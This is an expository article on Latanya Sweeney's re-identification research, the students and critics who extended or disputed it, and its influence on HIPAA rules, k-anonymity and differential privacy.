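# Latanya Sweeney's students and influence on data privacy research

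## The re-identification demonstrations and the researchers who worked with Sweeney

Latanya Sweeney is a computer scientist who showed in the 1990s that patients could be identified from medical records even after their names were removed. Her early experiments helped make data privacy a field of research. In 2013 she found that the online ads shown beside a searched name differed with the race the name suggested, a result that researchers studying algorithmic discrimination took up. Much of the later work came from students she trained, colleagues who repeated her experiments on new data, and critics who thought her most famous result proved less than it seemed to.

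In 2001, Sweeney became the first Black woman to earn a doctorate in computer science at MIT, according to *Latanya Sweeney*, a staff profile from Harvard's Shorenstein Center. She ran the Data Privacy Lab, first at Carnegie Mellon University and then at Harvard, and served as chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. She held her Harvard chair until 2026. Her website now describes her as a professor emerita and as president of the Techizen Institute, an independent nonprofit that grew out of the Public Interest Tech Lab, another group she founded at Harvard.

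Sweeney's early work used a simple method called a linkage attack. Before sharing records about people, an organisation de-identifies them by removing names and addresses and sometimes making other details less precise. The remaining data usually includes quasi-identifiers, which are details such as a birth date or ZIP code (the US postal code) that don't name anyone but can single a person out in combination. In a linkage attack, someone matches the quasi-identifiers in the de-identified records to the same details in a list that includes names. If the match is correct, the attacker has re-identified the record, meaning they know whose it is.

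### Students and collaborators

Three people wrote doctoral theses under Sweeney at Carnegie Mellon. Her CV, on the Data Privacy Lab website, lists her as each student's committee chair and graduate adviser. The students' names and years also appear on the *Latanya A. Sweeney* page of Academic Tree, a user-edited genealogy of researchers.

Bradley Malin finished in 2006 with a thesis on re-identifying people from the trails they leave across separate databases. He went to Vanderbilt University and made a career of measuring how much re-identification risk remains in health data. Ralph Gross finished in 2008 with a thesis on altering images of faces so that they no longer identify anyone. He pursued the idea in a start-up while teaching part-time at Carnegie Mellon. Xiaoqian Jiang, who finished in 2010, worked on prediction for medical decisions and then took a postdoctoral post at the medical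 school of the University of California, San Diego.

The evidence that Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye worked with Sweeney is weaker. Academic Tree lists him as a postdoctoral researcher with her, but anyone with an account can edit that site. His later work on re-identification from incomplete data is directly relevant to the dispute over her best-known experiment.

Jinyan Zang and Ji Su Yoo were research analysts at the Data Privacy Lab during Sweeney's years at Harvard. With Sweeney, they documented weaknesses in voter-information websites during the 2016 US election. Yoo later researched how technology can entrench existing inequalities. Zang earned a doctorate at Harvard in 2021, and his thesis, *Case Studies in Public Interest Technology*, covers Facebook's advertising algorithms, the predictability of Social Security numbers and a Wi-Fi system for COVID-19 contact tracing.

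Harvard's catalogue entry for Zang's thesis names no adviser. Sweeney and Zang are both listed as creators of the thesis data, *Replication Data for: Case Studies in Public Interest Technology*, and they wrote papers together. Zang was therefore a close collaborator, but this evidence doesn't show that he was her doctoral student.

The Data Privacy Lab's *People* page lists a much more loosely connected group, including the artist Brooke Singer among the lab's graduates and the computer scientists Manuel Blum and Luis von Ahn among past members. The list mixes students, affiliates and passing collaborators, so a place on it is not in itself evidence of influence.

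### The Weld case

In 1997 Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, learned that Massachusetts planned to widely share medical data about state employees. The Group Insurance Commission, which handled their health insurance, had removed names and addresses from its data but left each patient's date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code.

Sweeney begins her own account, in *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* (2015), by multiplying 365 birthdays, two sexes and a lifespan of about 78 years to get 56,940 possible combinations. The average ZIP code has only about 25,000 residents, less than half the number of combinations, so a large share of residents should have a combination that nobody else in their ZIP code shares. If people were spread evenly across the combinations, each resident's chance of being unique would be (1 − 1/56,940) raised to the power 24,999, or about 64 percent.

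Sweeney tested the idea on William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts. His birth date and home address in Cambridge were public knowledge. For $20 she bought the Cambridge voter list, which gave the name, address, birth date and sex of 54,805 registered voters.

Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, quotes the law professor Paul Ohm's account of how Sweeney found Weld's record. Six people in Cambridge shared Weld's birth date. Three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in Weld's ZIP code. Sweeney looked up Weld's birth date, sex and ZIP code in the insurance data and found a single record, which listed his diagnoses and prescriptions. According to Ohm, she then sent the record to Weld's office. Officials drafting the federal health privacy rule soon cited her Cambridge work.

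Re-identifying one governor left open how many other people the same three fields would expose. Sweeney estimated that they would single out 87 percent of Americans. Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards* repeats this figure beside the Weld story, as many other articles do. In 2006 Philippe Golle used a calculation much like the one above and got about 63 percent. On either figure, most Americans are unique on those three fields. But both figures assume that the attacker has a complete list of the population, and Sweeney's list was far from complete.

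### Barth-Jones's objection

Daniel Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, estimated the population of Cambridge at the time at about 99,435 by interpolating between the 1990 and 2000 censuses. The voter list therefore covered 55 percent of the city. It omitted children and some 31,000 adults. One of the missing men could have shared Weld's birth date and ZIP code, and there was no way to rule this out from the list.

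The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in Weld's ZIP code, 02138. The chance that none of the other 173 shared Weld's birthday is (364/365)^173, or 62 percent. If there were only 150 men of that age, the chance would be 66 percent. Barth-Jones concluded that identifying Weld from the voter list alone would have carried about a one-in-three chance of error, far more than a scientist would normally accept.

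That calculation understates the strength of the match. The 173 men include registered voters, and the voter list had already shown that no other registered man in Weld's ZIP code shared his birth date. Only an unregistered man could have made the match ambiguous. Barth-Jones estimated that about 35 percent of Cambridge adults were not on the list, which would leave about 61 men and put the chance that none of them shared Weld's birth date at about 85 percent. Even if one did, the record could still have been Weld's. The voter list was therefore good but not conclusive evidence for the match.

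Press coverage of Weld's illness is a bigger problem for the usual story. On 18 May 1996 Weld collapsed on stage at a college commencement, in front of cameras. Over the next days, the press reported his hospital, his admission and discharge dates, the tests he had and his diagnosis, influenza. Anyone with the insurance data could have searched for a one-night stay at Deaconess Waltham Hospital on that date and found the record without buying a voter list. Barth-Jones calls the voter list superfluous, and he is persuasive on this point. Sweeney's 2015 account omits the collapse and bases the match on the three demographic fields. In *Latanya Sweeney Fights for Data Privacy, One State at a Time*, a report of one of her talks, Black (2017) writes that Sweeney also knew Weld's medical condition, but wrongly calls it a heart attack.

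Governor Weld was also an easy target because he was 50 and lived in a ZIP code full of students. Of the roughly one thousand 20-year-old men in 02138, only about 6 percent would have had a unique birth date. Across Cambridge, Barth-Jones estimated that about 45,000 adults were unique on birth date, sex and ZIP code, and that around 29,000 of them, or 29 percent of the city's population, were on the voter list. That figure includes people whether or not they were state employees who had been hospitalized.

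Barth-Jones had a stake in the argument because his HIV research depends on de-identified data, and he feared that exaggerated stories would cut off access to it. He thought the Weld case had changed policy for the better, but he objected to people continuing to cite a match from 1997 as a measure of present risk.

Sweeney replied that critics, including Barth-Jones, had distorted the details of her experiments. She also explained why there were so few other cases. She wrote that more than 20 academic publications had turned down the Weld work. Computer science journals wanted a technical fix along with any attack, and health policy journals feared that publication would discourage data sharing. In an Illinois lawsuit, the state's public health department confirmed that she had re-identified children from the type of cancer, the ZIP code and the date of diagnosis. The court praised her skill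 and ordered her method sealed. The rejections and the court order account for the thin published record, but they did not answer the objection, which called for new, independently checked matches on people less famous than a governor.

A federal health agency had already sponsored one such test in 2011, which Barth-Jones cited to support his argument. The team took the records of about 15,000 hospital patients, de-identified to the standard of the federal privacy rule, and tried to match them to a commercial database of named people. The hospital system checked the suspected matches and found that two were correct. Sweeney objected that the team had only repeated her Weld method on data that had been redacted to prevent it, and had not tried other strategies that might have worked better.

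### Washington State

For *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data* (2013), Sweeney used a file that Washington State sold to anyone for $50. It held records of 648,384 hospital stays from 2011, nearly all of that year's stays in the state. Each record gave the patient's five-digit ZIP code, sex, age in years and months, hospital, month of discharge, length of stay and diagnoses. The federal health privacy rule does not cover states when they collect and release such data. At the time, 33 states sold or gave away similar files, and only three of those states met the federal standard.

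Sweeney got patients' names from news stories. She searched four Washington news sources for stories about people in hospital and found 66 articles with 90 identifiable patients. Nine had gone to hospitals in other states, which left 81. The stories typically gave a name, age, home town, hospital, date and cause, most often a road accident. Sweeney got birth dates and ZIP codes from an online public records service. She then translated each accident or illness into hospital diagnosis codes, and used the discharge month and length of stay to work out when each patient in the state file could have been admitted.

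A program compared the two sets and accepted only exact matches to a single record. If it found none, it tried again with one or two details left out. It matched 35 of the 81 people, or 43 percent. Another 21 people matched two or more records, and 25 matched none. Ten of the 35 matched records included sensitive information unrelated to the accident, such as venereal disease or drug dependency. Sweeney also hired a temporary worker with no technical training and gave her two days to solve five difficult cases. The worker solved all five using only free information on the internet.

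A Bloomberg reporter received the 35 matches, chose 14 to pursue and reached eight people by telephone. All eight matches were correct. This is weaker confirmation than the paper's summary suggests, according to which an independent third party verified every match. Even in a random sample, eight correct matches out of eight would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 70 percent, and the reporter did not choose at random. The confirmation is still stronger than in the Weld case, because patients who were strangers to the researcher confirmed that the records were theirs.

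Washington suspended distribution of the file and wrote a confidentiality agreement for all buyers to sign, a health department spokesman told reporters, according to Health Data Management's *States Review Rules After Patients Identified Via Health Records*. The state later split the data into three levels. Anyone can download summary tables, and anyone who signs an agreement can buy a redacted file for $50, but the full set of fields goes only to applicants who pass a review. This is one of the best-supported claims about Sweeney's influence, because the first changes came within days of the experiment and the state itself connected the two. California also changed its practice, but the other 28 states with rules looser than the federal standard did not.

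### Maine and Vermont

Some of those states argued that Washington's patients were unusually easy to tell apart because Washington, unlike most states, published ages in months. *Risks to Patient Privacy* (2018), by Yoo, Thaler and colleagues including Sweeney and Zang, tested that argument on two states with coarser data. The project came partly out of Sweeney's teaching. Alexandra Thaler joined it after taking her course on the politics of personal data, and seven students in a freshman seminar did the first round of data entry and matching.

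Maine's file cost $1,125 and held 105,808 hospital admissions from 2010, with age in years, home town and the quarter of the year. Vermont's was free and held 268,984 emergency department visits from 2011, but gave only an age group and a group of ZIP codes. As before, the team took named patients from local news stories, 244 in Maine and 47 in Vermont. A program first searched for records that matched each patient's hospital, place, sex, age and quarter. The researchers then read these records and kept those whose injuries and treatment fitted the news story.

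They reported a single matching record for 69 people in Maine (28 percent) and 16 in Vermont (34 percent). They then edited both files to meet Safe Harbor, the federal health privacy rule's checklist for de-identifying data, and searched again. Eight people in Maine and five in Vermont still matched one record each. Listing age in months had evidently made Washington's patients easier to find, but some patients in Maine and Vermont could be matched without it.

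These matches are less certain than Washington's because the team contacted no patients and assumed the method would be as accurate as it had been before. The Maine figures are also slightly inconsistent, since the two groups of matches the paper describes add up to 61, eight fewer than its total.

One detail in the Maine results lends Barth-Jones some support. Initially, 47 people matched exactly one record on hospital, town, sex, age and quarter. When the researchers compared the injuries with the news stories, they rejected 21 of those matches and kept 26. The likely reason is the one Barth-Jones gave, that a list with people missing from it produces false matches. Here the incomplete list was the hospital file. Some people whom the newspapers described as taken to hospital were never admitted, so the one record that seemed to fit them belonged to somebody else.

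There is no clear evidence that the study changed policy in either state. Maine introduced tiered access, applications and data use agreements in 2016, two years before the paper came out and a year before the seminar students began their matching. Yoo and colleagues welcomed the new rules but noted that even the most open tier was more detailed than Safe Harbor allows. They reported no change in Vermont.

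### What remains of the objection

Black is only partly right that the state studies prove Weld's fame had not mattered. Most of the Washington patients were ordinary people in car crashes, so an attacker can re-identify patients who are not public figures. But all three state studies began with news reports of a hospital stay, and in Maine the researchers used details of the injury to decide which matches to keep. Barth-Jones said the same kind of outside knowledge had made the re-identification possible in the Weld case. None of the studies shows an attacker starting from a voter list and finding the medical record of a stranger about whom nothing else is known.

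How reassuring that is depends on who else knows about a hospital stay, and Sweeney argued that many people do. An employer knows when a worker took sick leave, a lender hears that illness delayed a payment, and neighbours and relatives know much more. These people would not need a newspaper story to look for a patient's record. The percentages still need care, because the 43 percent in Washington is a share only of people whose hospital stays had been reported in the press with enough detail to search on. It does not directly measure the risk for the other 648,000 records in the file.

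In 2019 Luc Rocher, Julien Hendrickx and Sweeney's collaborator de Montjoye published a statistical model that estimates how likely a match is to be correct when the data are incomplete. Barth-Jones had tried to work out the same probability for Weld using census counts and a birthday calculation. With such a model, an attacker or a regulator can judge whether a match is credible without a perfect list of the population. A probability doesn't confirm a match, however, and confirmed matches remain scarce. Patients have confirmed eight of the 120 matches that Sweeney and her colleagues reported across the three states.

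## Bradley Malin's risk measurements and the rules on health data

Bradley Malin wrote his thesis under Sweeney about an attack that can work on records containing no birth date or ZIP code. His CV at Vanderbilt's Health Information Privacy Laboratory lists the title as *Trail Re-identification and Unlinkability in Distributed Databases*. He later estimated how often attacks like Sweeney's would succeed, and US regulators used both his numbers and hers.

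### Trail re-identification

In *How (Not) to Protect Genomic Data Privacy in a Distributed Network*, Malin and Sweeney (2004) imagine a patient with a genetic disease such as cystic fibrosis who goes to several hospitals for treatment. Each hospital sends his DNA to researchers without his name, but labels it with the hospital it came from. Each hospital also reports his stay to a state discharge database. Malin and Sweeney use the word "trail" for the set of hospitals where a person's data appear. If only one patient and only one DNA sample have a particular trail, the sample must be that patient's.

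Their worked example has three hospitals and four patients:

| Patient | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | DNA sample with the same trail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | yes | yes | no | acag…t |
| Mary | yes | no | yes | accg…a |
| Bob | no | yes | yes | cttg…a |
| Kate | no | no | yes | atcg…t |

No two patients share a trail, so an attacker can put a name to all four samples.

The attack can still work if a hospital withholds some DNA samples. Suppose Hospital 3 releases only Mary's sample. Bob's sample now appears only at Hospital 2, where both Bob and John were patients, so it could belong to either. But John's sample appears at Hospitals 1 and 2, and he is the only patient who went to both. Once the attacker matches John to his sample, the remaining sample at Hospital 2 must be Bob's.

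Three hospitals allow seven possible trails (2³ − 1), and ten hospitals allow 1,023. In theory, trails across a few dozen hospitals could distinguish every patient in a country. Real patients' trails are more alike, because patients go to hospitals near home and their doctors refer them to the same specialist centres. To see how much this mattered, Malin and Sweeney used hospital discharge records from Illinois for 1990 to 1997, with about 1.3 million discharges a year.

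Fiser (2006), in *How (not) to protect genomic data privacy in a distributed network*, a slide presentation on the paper, reproduces the results for eight genetic diseases. Of 1,149 cystic fibrosis patients, who had used 174 hospitals in total, 33 percent had a trail that nobody else shared. The figure was 50 percent for 419 patients with Huntington's disease, and 100 percent for the rarest disease, which had only four patients. Patients with rarer diseases tended to be easier for an attacker to identify, but not consistently. The figure for the most common disease, with 7,730 patients, was 37 percent, slightly higher than for cystic fibrosis.

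DNA also reveals a person's sex, so an attacker can match men and women separately. Combining the two results raises the share from 33 to about 41 percent for cystic fibrosis and from 50 to about 67 percent for Huntington's disease.

The experiment behind these percentages involved no DNA. According to Fiser, diagnosis codes stood in for it, so both sides of each match came from the same hospital file and a unique match could not be wrong. The experiment therefore measured how well hospital visits tell patients apart, not whether an outsider could name them. The public discharge file had no names either, so an attacker would first need to add them with a linkage attack like the one on Weld. If hospitals withheld some discharge records as well as some DNA, the method could produce false matches. Barth-Jones later raised much the same problem about incomplete voter lists.

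Malin and Sweeney also looked for a defence, and found that the system used by deCODE Genetics, an Icelandic company, resisted the attack because each person gave DNA at only one place and so left no trail. For hospitals that can't work that way, *Composition and Disclosure of Unlinkable Distributed Databases* (Malin and Sweeney, 2006) proposed a protocol that the hospitals run together before releasing any data. It ensures that the trail of each sensitive record fits at least a chosen number of people.

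### How Benitez and Malin measured the risk

A hospital deciding what patient data to release needs to know how many patients a re-identification attack would expose and what the attack would cost. Malin worked on this at Vanderbilt with his colleague Kathleen Benitez, and in 2010 they published estimates for every US state in *Evaluating re-identification risks with respect to the HIPAA privacy rule*.

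The federal health privacy rule is based on the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Benitez and Malin compared two kinds of data release that the rule allows without patients' consent. Under Safe Harbor, the data holder removes 18 kinds of identifier, and anyone may then use the data for any purpose. A limited data set can keep full birth dates and five-digit ZIP codes, but the recipient must sign a data use agreement, which often forbids re-identification.

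The census gives the number of people of each age, sex and race in a county but not their birthdays, so Benitez and Malin estimated how many would be unique. Suppose a group has n people whose birthdays fall at random on b possible days. As in the earlier calculation for a ZIP code, each person's chance of being unique is (1 − 1/b)^(n−1), so the expected number of unique people is:

n(1 − 1/b)^(n−1)

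Their example is a county with 200 Asian men aged 24. With n = 200 and b = 365, the formula gives 200 × (364/365)^199, or about 116 men who share their birthday with no one else in the group.

The other 84 men are still at some risk. If two men share a birthday, an attacker who assigns their two records at random will get both right half the time and neither right otherwise, which averages one correct match. The average is also one when three or more men share a birthday. The 200 men would have about 154 different birthdays, so an attacker with everyone's name and birth date could expect about 154 correct matches, but could be sure of only 116.

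Benitez and Malin first assumed an attacker with a complete list of the population. Depending on the state, between 10 and 60 percent of people would be unique in a limited data set, compared with 0.01 to 0.25 percent under Safe Harbor. The ranges are approximate, since the paper's Safe Harbor figure for Ohio, 0.0003 percent, is below the range. Both ranges may also be too low, because Benitez and Malin assumed less precise locations than the rules allow. Their limited data set gave the patient's county, though a real one could include the ZIP code. Their Safe Harbor data gave only the state, though Safe Harbor often allows the first three digits of the ZIP code.

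They then replaced the complete list with the voter lists that states provide. In late 2008 they asked election offices what their lists contained and what they cost. Ohio's list gave each voter's county and year of birth but not the full birth date. With that list, the share of Ohioans who would be unique in a limited data set fell from 18.7 percent to 0.002 percent. In Texas it didn't fall, because the voter list had every field the attacker needed.

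The cost per re-identification was the price of a list divided by the expected number of correct matches. Virginia's list was free and would yield about 3.2 million matches against a limited data set covering the whole state. In New Hampshire, each match would cost $827. Under Safe Harbor, the cost ranged from nothing in North Carolina to $17,000 in West Virginia, where an attacker could expect a single match.

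Benitez and Malin calculated these estimates without trying to identify anyone. They assumed that every patient was on the attacker's list, which makes the estimates a worst case for that list. The estimates don't cover other sources of names, such as the newspaper stories Sweeney started from in her Washington experiment. At $17,000, West Virginia's voter list is a poor tool for an attacker, but patients there may still be identifiable from other sources.

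Benitez and Malin start from Sweeney's Weld match and give it as a reason for studying voter lists. But they criticise later writers for assuming that anyone can cheaply buy a list with all the necessary details, and they found a wide gap between the perceived threat and the likely result. Two years before Barth-Jones published his critique, Malin, Sweeney's former student, was arguing that the Weld match was a poor guide to the risk in other places.

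### The federal privacy rule

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published the privacy rule in December 2000. In *Comments from Latanya Sweeney and the Data Privacy Lab*, Sweeney (2011) lists the rule as one of two federal regulations that cite her.

Safe Harbor blocks the attack Sweeney used on Weld. The data holder must reduce birth dates to the year and ZIP codes to their first three digits, or to 000 if the area those digits cover has 20,000 people or fewer. The rule leaves sex, the third field in the Weld match, unchanged.

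That fit doesn't prove that Sweeney's work produced the list. HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* notes that the original rule also referred to the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, a group concerned with how government agencies handle statistics. In 1994, three years before the Weld match, the committee had published a report on protecting individuals in released data. Officials therefore had other expert advice on the same problem, and Sweeney's experiment is best seen as one influence among several.

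As an alternative to Safe Harbor, the rule also allows a qualified expert to certify that the risk of re-identification is "very small", but it doesn't give a number. Sweeney proposed one. Under her Privacert model, a dataset passes if it makes no more people identifiable than Safe Harbor would, which she put at about 0.04 percent of the population. She reports that the company Quintiles was the first to use a version of the model and that insurers, data mining companies and government agencies followed. If so, the model had considerable practical influence, but the account is her own, and her university had licensed the software to a company called Privacert.

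### The breach notification rule

The same 0.04 percent figure soon helped the Federal Trade Commission decide which data counted as identifiable under its *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2009). The rule applied to companies outside HIPAA that kept health records online for their customers. If someone obtained identifiable records without permission, the company had to tell the people concerned.

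Several people who commented on the draft rule cited Sweeney's estimate that 0.04 percent of the population could be re-identified from de-identified data. Malin submitted a comment from his Vanderbilt laboratory that put the estimate for limited data sets at 68.4 percent, about 1,700 times as high. This is above the range he and Benitez published a year later, perhaps because the later study used counties instead of ZIP codes.

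After comparing the two figures, the Commission exempted de-identified data, so a company that lost such data did not have to notify anyone. It also reasoned that the company would have to re-identify its customers to send the notices, which would create a new danger. It refused a blanket exemption for limited data sets because the risk was too high. A company could still argue in a particular case that nobody was identifiable, for example if a hacker learned only that ten unnamed people in New York City took certain medicines.

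The Commission gave the estimates as grounds for its decision, which is stronger evidence of influence than a citation. The Center for Democracy & Technology and its partners cited Sweeney's 0.04 percent figure but objected that the standard for de-identified data did not protect consumers well enough. Columbia University cited the same figure and supported the exemption. The Commission sided with Columbia, so research best known for exposing the weakness of de-identification also helped excuse companies from reporting some breaches.

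Sweeney did not think 0.04 percent made the HIPAA standards safe. In 2011, when HHS was considering them for research in general, she called them "gravely inadequate". Her figure covers only people who are unique on year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code, and medical data often contain much more. A doctor's note might mention that a patient missed a month of a show in which she danced the lead, and Safe Harbor doesn't require anyone to delete that. A clinic might also remove the day and month from its records but send the records every evening, so the time of transmission reveals the date.

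She also pointed out that HHS was more careful with its own data. A public file of Medicare hospital claims from 2008 had protections that Safe Harbor does not require. It contained a 5 percent sample of patients, gave their ages in five-year bands and left out where they lived. It included a record only if at least 11 people in the Medicare population shared its combination of details.

The two correct matches in the federal test of 2011 are consistent with her estimate of 0.04 percent. At that rate, about six of the 15,000 patients would have been unique, and an attacker with an imperfect commercial database would probably miss some of them.

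### The HHS guidance

Malin's most direct influence on policy came through HHS. He writes in his *Curriculum Vitae* that he consulted for the department's Office for Civil Rights from 2009 to 2013, organised a public workshop on de-identification with federal officials, and led the drafting of the guidance that followed. HHS confirms much of this, thanking him for organising the workshop in March 2010 and for bringing together the ideas in the guidance. Sweeney and Barth-Jones both presented at the workshop.

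The HHS guidance adopts case-by-case risk measurement. HHS illustrates low risk with Sweeney's 0.04 percent figure and high risk with the estimate, cited to Sweeney and Golle, that more than half of Americans are unique on birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code. It also cites Benitez and Malin on how the price of a voter list affects risk. North Carolina's list was free, while Wisconsin's cost more than $15,000. An expert may therefore judge the same data riskier in one state than in the other.

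HHS was much less demanding about Safe Harbor. A data holder can't use this method if it actually knows that someone could identify a patient from the remaining data. HHS said that having read the re-identification research does not count as such knowledge, and that hospitals need not assume every recipient has a researcher's abilities. It cited several studies on this point, including Malin and Sweeney's 2004 paper on trails and Sweeney's workshop presentation.

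As a result, the guidance does not rule out the attack in Malin's own thesis. Safe Harbor's list doesn't mention DNA, and Fiser reads the rule as allowing the release of DNA data. HHS also says that data holders need not remove the names of health care providers, and an attacker needs hospital names to reconstruct a trail. A cautious hospital could decide that a DNA sequence falls under the list's final item, which covers any other unique identifying characteristic, but HHS did not tell hospitals to do so.

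Malin helped HHS draft guidance explaining an existing rule, and the guidance did not add to the rule's 18 identifiers. His expertise and his part in the drafting are well documented. Sweeney's share of the credit is less clear, since she supervised his thesis and supplied some of the evidence but did not write the guidance.

### The Illinois cancer registry case

The Illinois Supreme Court had already considered a similar question in *Southern Illinoisan v. Illinois Department of Public Health* (2006), the lawsuit in which Sweeney re-identified children with cancer. She used the three details that a newspaper had requested from the state's cancer registry about patients with a rare childhood cancer. Sweeney testified for the department, which had refused the request because state law protected information that would tend to lead to a patient's identity.

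The court accepted that Sweeney had identified the children but still ordered the release. It reasoned that she had exceptional knowledge and experience, and that the department had not shown that the general public could do the same.

Her later work in Washington State weakens that reasoning, since a temporary worker with no technical training also re-identified patients there. But those re-identifications started from news stories that named the patients, and the Illinois judges had no such evidence. The order sealing her method also made it harder for others to show that less expertise was enough.

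### Malin's current work

Malin still works on balancing privacy with the use of health data, now often in connection with artificial intelligence. In *Bradley Malin*, a 2026 Vanderbilt University profile, he warns about chatbots that make people feel they are talking to a real health care provider but don't have to follow the HIPAA rules that bind human providers. The Federal Trade Commission faced a similar gap in the rules in 2009 with companies that stored health records online.

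Malin has also continued to work with people from Sweeney's circle. His CV at the Health Information Privacy Laboratory lists a federal grant of about $3.5 million, from 2022 to 2026, for the ethics group of Bridge2AI, a National Institutes of Health programme on artificial intelligence. One of his co-leaders was Xiaoqian Jiang, who also wrote his thesis under Sweeney. Another grant, from 2020, funded a method for assessing the privacy risk of sharing data about individuals during a pandemic. This method extends the approach he took with Benitez.

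Malin told Vanderbilt University that a mentor had taught him that scientists have a duty to share their expertise with policymakers. He did not name the mentor, though the description would fit Sweeney. He also said that his students have taken the privacy principles they learned at Vanderbilt to Google, Meta and Amazon.

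## From k-anonymity to differential privacy

Sweeney also proposed k-anonymity, a defence against the linkage attack. She developed it with the computer scientist Pierangela Samarati in a 1998 technical report and set it out at length in *k-Anonymity* (2002), where the Weld match illustrates the problem. The method requires every record in a release to share its quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 others, so an attacker who knows someone's birth date, sex and ZIP code finds at least k candidates.

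### A table with k = 2

A data holder can reach k-anonymity by generalising values, which means making them less precise, or by suppressing them, which means leaving them out. Suppose a clinic wants to release four records with k = 2:

| Original details | Released details | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| born 1961, female, 02138 | born 1960s, female, 0213* | asthma |
| born 1964, female, 02139 | born 1960s, female, 0213* | diabetes |
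| born 1972, male, 02141 | born 1970s, male, 0214* | influenza |
| born 1978, male, 02142 | born 1970s, male, 0214* | hypertension |

Every row in the original table is unique, but each row in the released version has the same identifying details as at least one other. Someone looking for a neighbour born in 1961 finds two women and can't tell whether the neighbour has asthma or diabetes.

A table can satisfy k-anonymity and still reveal a diagnosis. Suppose a clinic's table contains two women with the same age range and postcode, and both have diabetes. An attacker who knows that his neighbour is one of them learns that she has diabetes, even though he can't tell which record is hers. The table satisfies k-anonymity with k = 2 because k-anonymity does not restrict the diagnosis column. Ashwin Machanavajjhala and colleagues described this problem in *l-Diversity* (2006) and proposed a stricter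 rule of the same name. In its simplest form, l-diversity requires every group of matching records to contain at least l different values of the sensitive field. With l = 2, the clinic would have to merge the two women's group with one that includes another diagnosis before releasing the table.

That repair can fail when two organisations release data about the same person. Suppose a woman with diabetes attends two hospitals, and each puts her in a group with two diagnoses. The first hospital's group has asthma and diabetes, and the second's has diabetes and hepatitis. Each release is 2-diverse, but an attacker who knows she went to both for the same condition can work out that she has diabetes, the only diagnosis in both groups. Srivatsava Ganta, Shiva Kasiviswanathan and Adam Smith studied such attacks in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008). Sweeney had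 already warned in 2002 that successive releases of one table could undo k-anonymity. She advised data holders to take earlier releases into account, which two hospitals can't do if they don't know of each other's releases.

k-anonymity also depends on the data holder guessing correctly which fields an attacker will know. In Sweeney's own Washington experiment, the newspapers supplied the hospital and the nature of the injury. A file that was k-anonymous only on birth date, sex and ZIP code could still have exposed those patients.

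### Dinur and Nissim's reconstruction attack

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim studied privacy in published statistics. In *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003), they considered a database with one secret bit for each of n people, such as whether the person has a certain disease. An analyst cannot see the records and may only ask how many people in a chosen group have the disease.

If a database gives exact answers, an analyst can expose anyone in it with two questions. To learn about Alice, the analyst asks about a group that includes her, then about the same group without her, and subtracts. Dinur and Nissim proved that adding small errors to the answers doesn't protect people. If every error is much less than √n, where n is the number of people in the database, an attacker who asks about enough random groups can reconstruct nearly the whole database.

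The attacker searches for a database whose counts match all the answers, allowing for the errors. If a candidate database is wrong about a sizeable share of the n people, its count for a random group will typically differ from the true count by around √n. When the errors in the answers are much smaller than that, at least one answer will rule the candidate out, so any database that matches them all must be nearly correct. For 10,000 people, √n is 100, so errors of about ten in each count would give little protection against an attacker who can ask enough questions.

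The proof does not require a voter list or quasi-identifiers. It applies to totals, which many people had regarded as the safe alternative to releasing records, and it implies that the noise must grow with the number of questions answered.

### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and others turned this into a general method in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006). Their condition, soon known as differential privacy, applies to the procedure that produces a release, whereas k-anonymity is a property of the finished table.

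Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's data. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs:

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S]

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets how strong the protection is. When ε is 0, the output doesn't depend on any individual and is useless. When ε is small, whatever an attacker sees would have been almost as likely if one person's data had been different.

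Randomised response, a survey technique from the 1960s, satisfies differential privacy. A researcher asks people whether they have used an illegal drug, and each person privately tosses a coin. They answer truthfully if it lands heads; otherwise they toss again and say yes for heads or no for tails. Someone who has used the drug says yes with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone who hasn't says yes with probability 1/4. The ratio between these probabilities is 3, as it is for a no, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

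A yes therefore proves little about the person who gave it, but the researcher can still estimate the fraction p of people who have used the drug. The expected share of yes answers is 1/4 + p/2. If 400 of 1,000 people say yes, the estimate of p is 2 × (0.4 − 0.25), or 30 percent.

Asking the same person twice, with new coin flips, raises the ratio for two yes answers to 9 and ε to 2 ln 3. Repeated releases still weaken privacy, but at a rate the data holder can calculate in advance. The bound also holds whatever else the attacker knows, so the data holder needn't guess which fields are quasi-identifiers.

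Dwork and colleagues add random noise with a typical size of 1/ε to counts, because one person can change a count by at most one. An error of a few people makes little difference in a county of 50,000 but can make the figure for a city block with 12 residents useless.

### How the differential privacy literature uses Sweeney's work

Dwork and colleagues presented their 2006 paper as part of a line of research that began with Dinur and Nissim. Its central idea, measuring how much one person's data can change an answer and scaling the noise to match, did not come from k-anonymity.

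In her 2007 survey, *An Ad Omnia Approach to Defining and Achieving Private Data Analysis*, Dwork uses the Weld match as an example of a linkage attack and presents k-anonymity as Sweeney's proposed solution. She rejects it because a k-anonymous table can still reveal a great deal about individuals, then discusses l-diversity and its failure under repeated releases. In her account, Sweeney found a real problem, and k-anonymity was the first of several inadequate fixes.

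Dwork and Aaron Roth's standard textbook, *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014), uses the Weld case and a similar attack on film ratings released by Netflix in its opening chapter as evidence that removing names doesn't make rich data anonymous. Dwork and Roth then explain that differential privacy neutralises linkage attacks because its guarantee doesn't depend on what other data the attacker has. They credit Sweeney with the medical linkage and Dinur and Nissim with the first reconstruction attacks.

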